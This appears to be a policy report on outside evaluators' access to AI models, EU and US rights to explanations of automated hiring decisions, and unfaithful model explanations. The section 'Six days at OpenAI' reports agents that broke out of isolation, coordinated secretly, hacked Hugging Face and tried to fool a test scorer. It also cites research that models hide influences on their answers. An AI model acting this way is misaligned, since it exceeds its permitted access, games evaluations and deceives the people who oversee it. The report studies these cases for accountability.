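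Data protection authorities can already demand from the employer and the vendor all the personal data and other information they need for an investigation, including the applicant's CV text and score. Article 58 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives them this power. They cannot order a company to produce a log that it never made, but they may be able to penalise it for failing to account for how it used the applicant's data.

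### "Appropriate access" in the Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers evaluators whom the companies appoint. According to Lawfare, its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act.

Signatories to the code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code describes three standards that might make a practice appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art", and "more innovative" methods. But it does not specify what kinds of access these standards require. Charnock and colleagues worked this out by comparing the code's requirements with what companies had already provided and what researchers had proposed.

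| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Matching standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's reasoning text; versions saved during training | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and the safety filters' responses | Adds settings used when the model runs, and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
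| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) and custom training objectives | Adds a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues base their case for AL1 largely on the text of the code. For example, signatories must give outside evaluators who monitor released models access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to the models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get at least as much access before release, since the security risk is similar. For AL2, they cite cases in which companies had already offered each kind of model access. They think every leading company could provide AL2 now without serious risk, using existing protections such as confidentiality agreements.

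The levels are a proposal. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement, so the AI Office could interpret it differently. They also acknowledge that they worked from public information, so companies may have given some evaluators more access than anyone has reported.

The lowest access level includes the provider's system prompt because the evaluators need to know how the provider has set up its own product. The payroll vendor wrote a different system prompt, which no level includes.

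### What outside evaluators have received

As of January 2026, companies had often fallen short of even the lowest level. Outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no case of outsiders using white-box access to evaluate a closed model.

Evaluators also had limited information. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, but METR could not compare the two sets of results itself. Government testers sometimes received more information. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters worked and where they were known to fail.

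Brundage and colleagues reached a similar view of current practice. They propose four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely largely on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

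The two papers aren't fully independent evidence, because Casper and Homewood contributed to both. But their central facts come from the companies' own published reports, and a company has little reason to understate the access it gave.

### Testing by the US government

In the United States, pre-release testing has mostly depended on developers' agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let a government testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their major models before and after release. In June 2026, an executive order called for a wider "voluntary framework" that could give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, so the longest possible pre-release test would be about as long as the EU's code recommends.

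The order said it created no licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis cited earlier concluded that the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models amounted to licensing in practice. A company that expects similar restrictions may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" test, so agreed and compelled access are harder to tell apart than the order suggests.

The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose details of how the framework operates, so outsiders can't tell how deep the government's access goes or what it tests for. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model helps with hacking could help hackers. The reason for withholding the length of each test and the type of access is less clear.

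### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave one another messages and began working together to cheat. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to look for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

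No US law forced OpenAI to let anyone investigate. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on advanced AI, which defines reportable incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the arrangement and their findings.

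They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI put them to other uses?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the main things they did, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning develop?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's investigation, its plans to prevent another breach, and how the behaviour had arisen during training.

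Within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, but took no payment.

During their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. That selection could easily overrepresent the attackers. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler search for the address of the message board where the agents posted. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor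 given hiring records could similarly check whether a random sample of known applicants appears in them.

The investigators could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the activity, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either. They could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems themselves. There was far too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught GPT-5.6 Sol making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

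OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, except for the description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators added a statement at the top that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The statement is a useful safeguard because readers would otherwise have no idea how much was missing. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, details that might have helped explain why the agents behaved as they did.

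OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of the incident, including why its safeguards failed. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The admission is probably true, since a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing failure, but the public has only OpenAI's word that it has fixed the problem.

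Greenblatt (2026) called the inquiry "an excellent precedent". A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that the law compel access after serious incidents, citing the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Both have a point, because the investigators established a great deal about what the agents did, mostly from records and without querying the main model, but were not allowed to ask whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

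### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission can ask some of the questions that the agreement with OpenAI excluded. In October 2026 it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

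By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to do so, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can evaluate a model without opening formal proceedings, so the delay does not by itself prevent a deeper examination.

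The research exemption in the Act may be a bigger obstacle. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. On a literal reading, the Commission could demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the activity, but not to the model behind the rest. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers that.

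The AI Office also has limited staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety. A team that small could not thoroughly evaluate every leading model after each update.

### A legal right of access for researchers

None of these powers lets academics demand access for their own research. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closer. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. Their project must study the systemic risks these services pose, which include discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights,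 or the measures taken against those risks.

If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge. By contrast, the company being studied does the vetting in OpenAI's cyber programme and could redact the report in the Hugging Face inquiry.

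Data requested under Article 40 could include a good deal about how a platform ranks what people see, but this route does not include Congress-style subpoena powers or access to a model's weights as such. LinkedIn is covered, so a researcher could ask for data on whether it shows certain job advertisements more often to men. She could not use Article 40 to examine the payroll vendor's tool, which is not a platform large enough to be covered.

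Access to non-public data began only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A simpler right to study data that is already public on these platforms has existed for longer, but its record is fairly discouraging. Platforms used to give researchers much of this data voluntarily. Twitter ended free use of its API in February 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. Both changes disrupted research that relied on this access.

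The legal right did not immediately replace what researchers had lost. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome to request public data. In December, almost two years after opening its case against X, formerly Twitter, it fined the company €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. A legal right to data can therefore take years to enforce against an unwilling company, which may be too late for research on an election or a hiring season.

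### Who gets deep access, and for what

The deepest access goes mainly to people who study dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for that work, and they read the code's recommended 20 days as applying to risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The AI Act's timetable reflects a similar priority. The Commission could test leading models from August 2026, while the main duties for hiring, credit and benefits tools will start 16 months later.

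There are good reasons for some of this difference. Someone who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon may need a version without safeguards, and she can't learn the answer from an average over many CVs. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that internal access adds relatively little to estimates of the gap between groups. In line with this, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city has enforced since 2023, requires an independent bias audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor can calculate these rates without seeing the model.

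Auditors of hiring tools would therefore gain little from equal access to the weights. Vendor accounts and deployment records would help them, but the laws and agreements for testing leading models rarely provide these. In Brundage and colleagues' plan for frontier audits, a biased hiring score could count as unintended system behaviour, but an audit of the AI company would still miss an error in the vendor's software. Article 74 suits the payroll case better than Article 92 because it covers the finished tool.

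### What confidentiality keeps from the public

A regulator with full access may still be unable to share what it finds. Under the AI Act, authorities and experts appointed by the European Commission must protect trade secrets, including source code. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against an AI company, the company can see the documents cited in those findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file. The Commission's rules give no similar access to affected people or the public, and anyone who obtains documents this way may use them only in proceedings under the AI Act. The company's lawyers therefore could not pass them to the payroll applicant for a discrimination claim.

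Secrecy of this kind can also make more access possible, because a company will probably resist less if it knows its source code will not reach a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This works if the public version has enough detail for outsiders to judge the result, such as what the auditors could see, how many cases they tested, and what the company refused to provide.

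The most useful results about a hiring tool may already be public. New York City requires employers to publish a summary of the tool's bias audit, including selection rates and the ratios between groups. A rejected applicant could learn from these figures, for example, that the tool shortlists women at 70% of the rate for men, and cite this when asking for a review. A competitor could learn very little about the tool from them.

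## What information reaches the affected person

A rejected applicant in New York may be able to look up how often a hiring tool shortlists women, but those figures don't explain her own rejection. For an applicant rejected for a payroll job in a two-line email to learn more, information would have to pass from the AI company to the tool's vendor, then to the employer, and then to her. EU law requires each company to pass on some information, but most of it describes the model or the tool in general, and some of these duties do not apply yet.

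### From the AI company to the vendor

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model prepares two sets of documentation. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the fuller set. Companies that build on the model get a shorter one, including the tasks the model suits, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Punzi and colleagues, who trace this information through a recruitment tool, point out that the shorter set leaves out the details of how the provider trained the model and the reasons for its main design choices. The provider may also withhold trade secrets. The EU's code of practice adds a standard form, but in their view it supplies little of the missing information.

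The vendor might learn little about hiring even from the fuller set, because the provider may never have tested how its model scores CVs. But the vendor can find out a good deal itself. Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements for recruitment tools into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, and gave examples of evidence that would answer some of the questions. A vendor with ordinary API access can keep its prompt templates, compare scores across groups and languages, and remove one item at a time from a CV to see how the score changes. With an open model, it can also use the model's internals to estimate which parts of a CV affected the score.

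The checklist was developed with a bank's software and compliance teams and has not yet been tested with users or job applicants. It shows where the law leaves vendors without enough information, but not how often vendors fail to get what they need.

A contract can add to the legal minimum. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The Act also encourages the AI Office to recommend standard terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not published any. Without them, a small vendor that buys access through an API has little bargaining power and will probably get the provider's usual terms.

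### From the vendor to the employer

The vendor must give the employer instructions for use. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks to fundamental rights, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. The tool must also be transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output.

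Qualifiers weaken the items that would help a rejected applicant most. The vendor has to describe how well the tool performs for specific groups only "when appropriate", and how the tool can help explain its output only "where applicable". The list does not include the system prompt or the underlying model's name.

The instructions also describe the tool in general. The employer might learn from them that the tool handles two-column CVs badly, but not that it dropped the second page of one applicant's CV. The employer would need a contract that gives it each candidate's extracted text and score, notice when the vendor changes models, and the right to have a case rerun. Punzi and colleagues mention model contract clauses, drafted with the European Commission's support, for public bodies that buy AI. A private employer could borrow from these, but it would have to think to do so before anyone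 complained.

### From the employer to the applicant

Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The notice need not name the tool or include the score. Employers must also inform staff representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, applies this to recruitment tools. A works council could therefore ask about a tool before any applicant has reason to.

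Article 86 gives the applicant the right to ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. Unlike the data protection rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human is involved in the decision, so the employer can't avoid giving an explanation by showing that a recruiter took part.

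Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply, gives her no copy of the records, and does not oblige the employer to reconsider. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not expressly require this, so whether the information must meet that standard depends largely on how courts interpret "meaningful".

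| Step | What the AI Act requires | Applies from | What a contract may add | What the recipient may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company to vendor | Basic documentation of the model | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Test results, log-probabilities, technical help | Details of the training and design |
| Vendor to employer | Instructions for use | December 2027 | Candidates' scores and extracted text, the prompt, reruns | What happened in an individual case |
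| Employer to applicant | Notice that it uses the tool | December 2027 | Usually nothing, as the applicant has no contract | The score, the cut-off and the reasons |
| Employer to applicant, on request | An explanation of the decision | August 2026, but with doubts | Usually nothing | The records needed to check the explanation |

Under the dates in the table, a vendor may already have documentation from the AI company more than two years before it must give the employer any of its own. The law firm Cooley notes that model providers' duties have been in force since August 2025, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a later deadline for older models.

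### Whether the right to an explanation applies yet

For hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III, the July 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act, with one minor exception, until 2 December 2027. Section 1 contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Section 2 sets the requirements for the system, including Article 13, and Section 3 sets the duties of vendors and employers, including Articles 25 and 26. The legislators said they postponed these sections because the technical standards and national authorities were late.

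Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments did not postpone it, so it became applicable on 2 August 2026 with the rest of the Act. But an employer has two arguments for refusing to give an explanation before December 2027.

One argument against applying Article 86 now is that no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk yet. Article 86 covers high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", but Article 6(2), which makes the systems on that list high-risk, is in a postponed section. A job applicant could reply that Annex III lists recruitment tools regardless, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

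The other argument, based on the exemption for existing tools, is harder to answer. Article 111(2) exempts tools on the market by December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers "operators", including the employers who use the tools. Every hiring tool in use today qualifies, so under a literal reading no employer has to explain anything yet. The preamble to the amendments suggests a narrower purpose, since it describes the exemption as a way to give vendors time and spare them new requirements and certification. The narrower reading makes more sense, because an employer can explain a decision without any redesign of the tool. But the literal reading fits the wording better, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone until a court settles the question.

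She might also struggle to find an authority to complain to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published in summer 2026, only a minority of member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcing the Act.

### Asking for the data itself

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already entitles the applicant to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month, whether or not a person took part in the decision. That should include the CV text the tool extracted and her score of 64. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data, and a CV score is much the same kind of thing.

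The cut-off and the system prompt are harder to get this way because they are not information about her. For those she needs Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It refers to decisions covered by Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The employer will say that a recruiter made the decision, but two Court of Justice rulings on credit scores weaken that defence.

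#### SCHUFA: one firm scores and another decides

A German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces a credit score, that is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

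The payroll case fits this reasoning well. The recruiter never opened the file of anyone who scored below 70, so the score determined who was rejected. An employer whose recruiters read low-scoring applications and sometimes shortlisted them would have a better defence. A court would have to look at what the recruiters did, and the vendor's logs might show whether anyone had opened an applicant's file.

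The cases differ in whom the applicant should ask. SCHUFA calculated scores as its own business and was responsible for them under data protection law. A hiring vendor usually handles CVs on the employer's instructions, which makes it a "processor" and leaves the employer responsible. Under the GDPR, their contract must require the vendor to help the employer answer requests like the applicant's, and the vendor must impose equivalent duties on any company it uses to process the data, such as the AI provider. So the employer can't simply reply that the vendor has the information.

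#### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. Another court, asked to enforce that finding, wanted to know what the company had to provide.

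The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court suggested telling the person how far changes in that data would have altered the result. The payroll applicant, for example, could learn that one more year of experience would have raised her score to 73.

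The court wanted an explanation concise and clear enough for the person to use in challenging the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could learn anything from a complex formula. The applicant would learn even less from a model's weights. However, the court did not consider whether her expert might need the algorithm to check an explanation.

The court also limited companies' ability to refuse access by claiming trade secrets. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The court held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. An authority could, for instance, let the payroll applicant see the instruction to ignore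 career gaps while withholding the rest of the system prompt.

This procedure helps only people who are prepared to bring a complaint. *Inside Privacy*, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the court gave little detail on how to describe the "procedure and principles". The blog predicts that courts will draw on the ruling when they interpret Article 86 of the AI Act. That seems likely, since both provisions require a meaningful explanation. Using the ruling this way would support BEUC's view that people must be able to use what they receive.

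### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR in the same package that led to the AI Act amendments, but the law adopted in July 2026 did not include this change. Companies may already make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into a contract. The proposal would make clear that they can rely on this exception even if a human could have made the decision. An employer could then more easily justify automated screening, but applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention and contest the result.

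Another, less noticed proposal in the package could hurt applicants more. It would let companies refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Someone who wants her score to prepare a discrimination claim arguably has another purpose. Whether that would count as abuse would depend on the final wording and the courts, but employers would have a new reason to delay.

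### What US law requires

In the United States, people who are refused a loan have a much firmer right to reasons than people who are refused a job. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give a rejected borrower the specific main reasons or say that the borrower can ask for them. Under the implementing rules, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, so if the payroll applicant had been applying for a loan, "you scored 64 and needed 70" would not have been a lawful answer. The reasons must also describe factors that the lender actually considered.

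The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, applied them to AI in circulars in 2022 and 2023. It told lenders that using a complex model does not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that they cannot pick the closest item on a standard form if it does not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025. The withdrawal removed its official interpretation and suggests less active enforcement, but the statute and the rules requiring specific reasons remain.

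A job applicant has a comparable federal right only in some situations. If an employer intends to reject her because of a background check or other report from a consumer reporting agency, it must first give her a copy. The bureau said in a 2024 circular that some algorithmic scores of workers count as such reports, but it withdrew that circular too. It is disputed whether a vendor that scores CVs for an employer is a consumer reporting agency.

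State and city rules require some disclosure. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in hiring to tell applicants. New York City requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using an automated tool on them, and to list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Neither rule entitles a candidate to the reasons for her score.

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, then repealed it and re-enacted it in a different form before it took effect. The new version, due to apply from 1 January 2027, provides for notice that an automated system is influencing an important decision, an explanation after an adverse result, and a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

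One of California's two sets of rules comes from its privacy agency. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology for decisions such as hiring must give notice beforehand and, on request, explain the technology's logic and how they used its output, though they may withhold trade secrets. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The payroll recruiter would probably not meet that test.

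California's separate civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for logs, so an applicant who complains a year after being rejected might find more evidence in California than in the EU.

### Explaining a model the employer cannot inspect

Employers cannot explain the internal workings of a model that runs on another company's servers, but most of what an applicant needs to know comes from records or from rerunning her case, as the table below shows.

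| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Did software screen her application, and did a person read it? | Employer | Its own records |
| What were her score and the cut-off? | Employer, perhaps with the vendor's help | The scores and settings |
| What text and instructions did the model receive? | Vendor | The full request, if it kept a copy |
| Would a different detail have changed her score? | Vendor | Repeated reruns, while the model is available |
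| Did the AI company's own tests find a relevant bias? | Provider | Its internal test results |
| How did the model's internal computation produce 64? | Possibly nobody; the provider is best placed to investigate | The weights and activations |

An employer with decent records could tell the applicant that software compared the first page of her CV with the job description and gave her a score of 64, and that the recruiter read only applications scoring 70 or more. This would explain the AI system's role and reveal that the second page was missing. To explain the score, the employer could ask the vendor to rerun the CV with the second page restored or a career gap removed. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests this kind of explanation, and the vendor can produce it without the model's weights.

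Credit scoring offers a partial precedent. US lenders have long bought scores from outside companies that calculate them with secret formulas, and each score comes with codes for the main reasons it was not higher. The lender does not need to see the formula because its supplier provides the reasons. An employer could likewise refuse to buy a hiring tool that came without reasons for its results.

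The comparison is imperfect because a traditional credit scorecard adds up points for each factor, and a language model has no such list. With a scorecard, the company can calculate exactly how much a late payment lowered the score. With a language model, reruns can show that a career gap lowered the score by 5 points on average, but the effect may depend on the rest of the CV, and the reruns may miss a factor nobody thought to change. These limits justify some uncertainty in the explanation, but they don't justify sending the applicant only a two-line email.

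An employer that can't interpret the tool's scores will have trouble overseeing the tool as well as explaining its scores. A recruiter who doesn't know why someone scored 64 can't tell when to override the score. Once Articles 13 and 26 apply, the vendor must supply a tool whose output the employer can interpret, and the employer must assign competent people to oversee it.

### Why the model's own reasons may be wrong

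The easiest way to produce an explanation is to ask the model for one. The vendor's prompt could request a score and a two-sentence justification, which the employer could paste into the rejection email. The justification would probably sound sensible. For example, "The candidate has limited experience with payroll software" is a good reason to reject an applicant for a payroll clerk job, and her CV might support it.

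Part of the problem is the order in which a language model writes its answer. It writes piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so if the score comes first, the justification can't have caused it. The model is writing a plausible reason for a score it has already given. If the justification comes first, it can influence the score, but so can everything else in the CV, including things the justification leaves out.

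Experiments have shown that models sometimes leave out influences on their answers when they explain them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models that reason at length before answering. When a hint in the prompt changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

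These models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more of what influences their answers. The tasks were mostly test questions with planted hints, so the results don't show how often a hiring model gives the wrong reason for a score. But a name or a career gap could affect a score in the same way as a hint, without appearing in the justification. The employer would then give the applicant a false explanation in good faith, and she would have no way to tell. She might spend a year learning payroll software when the career gap was the reason she didn't get an interview.

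A false justification would also fail the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". To test the model's reason before sending it to the applicant, the vendor could add payroll software experience to her CV, run the edited CV through the model several times and see whether the score rises.

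## What evidence can overturn a decision

Suppose the vendor runs that test and the score rises when it adds payroll software experience to the applicant's CV. The applicant would then have a true explanation but no grounds to demand a different result, because an employer is allowed to reject people for lack of experience. To get the rejection overturned, she needs evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define what makes a decision wrong and which evidence could show it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a legal right for people to gather some of this evidence by testing the system themselves.

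### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues compare what the decision-maker did with what it should have done by its own standards. In the payroll case, 1 means shortlisting the applicant and 0 means rejecting her.

- The normatively correct decision is d* = y, where y is 1 if she would do the job well and 0 if she would not. The employer wants to know y but cannot observe it.
- The epistemically correct decision is the one that accurate facts and an accurate model would support: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x is the set of true facts about her that the tool considers, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those facts would do the job well, and τ is the employer's cut-off.
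- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ is the data the tool had about her and p̂ is the model's estimate.

A person can contest a decision, d̂(x̃), on normative grounds if it differs from the right decision, d*, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from d(x), the decision that the decision-maker's own standard would give with the full record and an accurate estimate. Suppose an employer shortlists applicants who have at least a 0.70 probability of doing the job well. Of people with one applicant's record, 75% would do it well, but the model reads only half her CV and estimates 0.64, so the employer rejects her. She has epistemic grounds because she met the employer's own standard. She might still be among the 25% who would do the job badly, in which case the rejection was right by luck and she has no normative grounds.

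This approach holds employers to goals they already have, which is useful because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. But it gives her no way to challenge the goals themselves. If managers have always rated women's work unfairly, a model could predict those ratings perfectly and still discriminate. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such ethical objections aside. The definitions also apply only loosely to a language model, because its score of 64 is not a measured probability.

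### Errors near a case

Common explanation methods can show that a model makes mistakes without showing that it was wrong about the person asking. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three of these methods. A counterfactual explanation finds a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for inputs close to a given case, to show whether each feature raises or lowers the output. An anchor is a rule, such as "loan longer than 31 months", under which the model nearly always gives the same answer to similar cases. People then compare these findings with common-sense expectations, such as that two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer.

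Suppose one number x, between 0 and 1, describes each loan applicant and equals their real probability of repayment. The bank lends when its model estimates that probability to be above a cut-off of 0.5, but the model is faulty. It estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is rejected, while one with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The rejected applicant can prove that the model treats two very similar people differently, so it must be wrong about one of them. But the model's mistake was to approve the other applicant, since both have a real probability of repayment below 0.5.

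LIME can mislead in the same way. At x = 0.60, it would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the real probability rises. The model's estimate of 0.80 is too high, but the decision is right because the real probability of 0.60 is also above the cut-off.

The absurd result mentioned earlier, in which asking for a larger loan would have helped, also occurs in real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and found a rejected applicant who had asked for 1,344 and would have been approved if they had asked for 1,382.

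### Equally good models that disagree

Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues count it as evidence against a decision, because an employer using one of these models has no grounds for trusting it over the others.

Suppose 20 such models assess the same applicant, and 13 reject her while 7 accept her. Either the rejections or the acceptances are wrong, so at least 7 of the 20 models (35%) are wrong about her. In general, the minimum share of models that are wrong is the smaller of the two shares.

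The 35% figure describes a model picked at random, so it is not the chance that her rejection was wrong. The employer used a particular model, which may have been among those that were right. The smaller share can also hide the most suspicious cases. It is 5% if 19 models accept her and only the employer's rejects her, but it is also 5% if 19 reject her and one accepts her. She should therefore ask how many models accepted her and how many rejected her.

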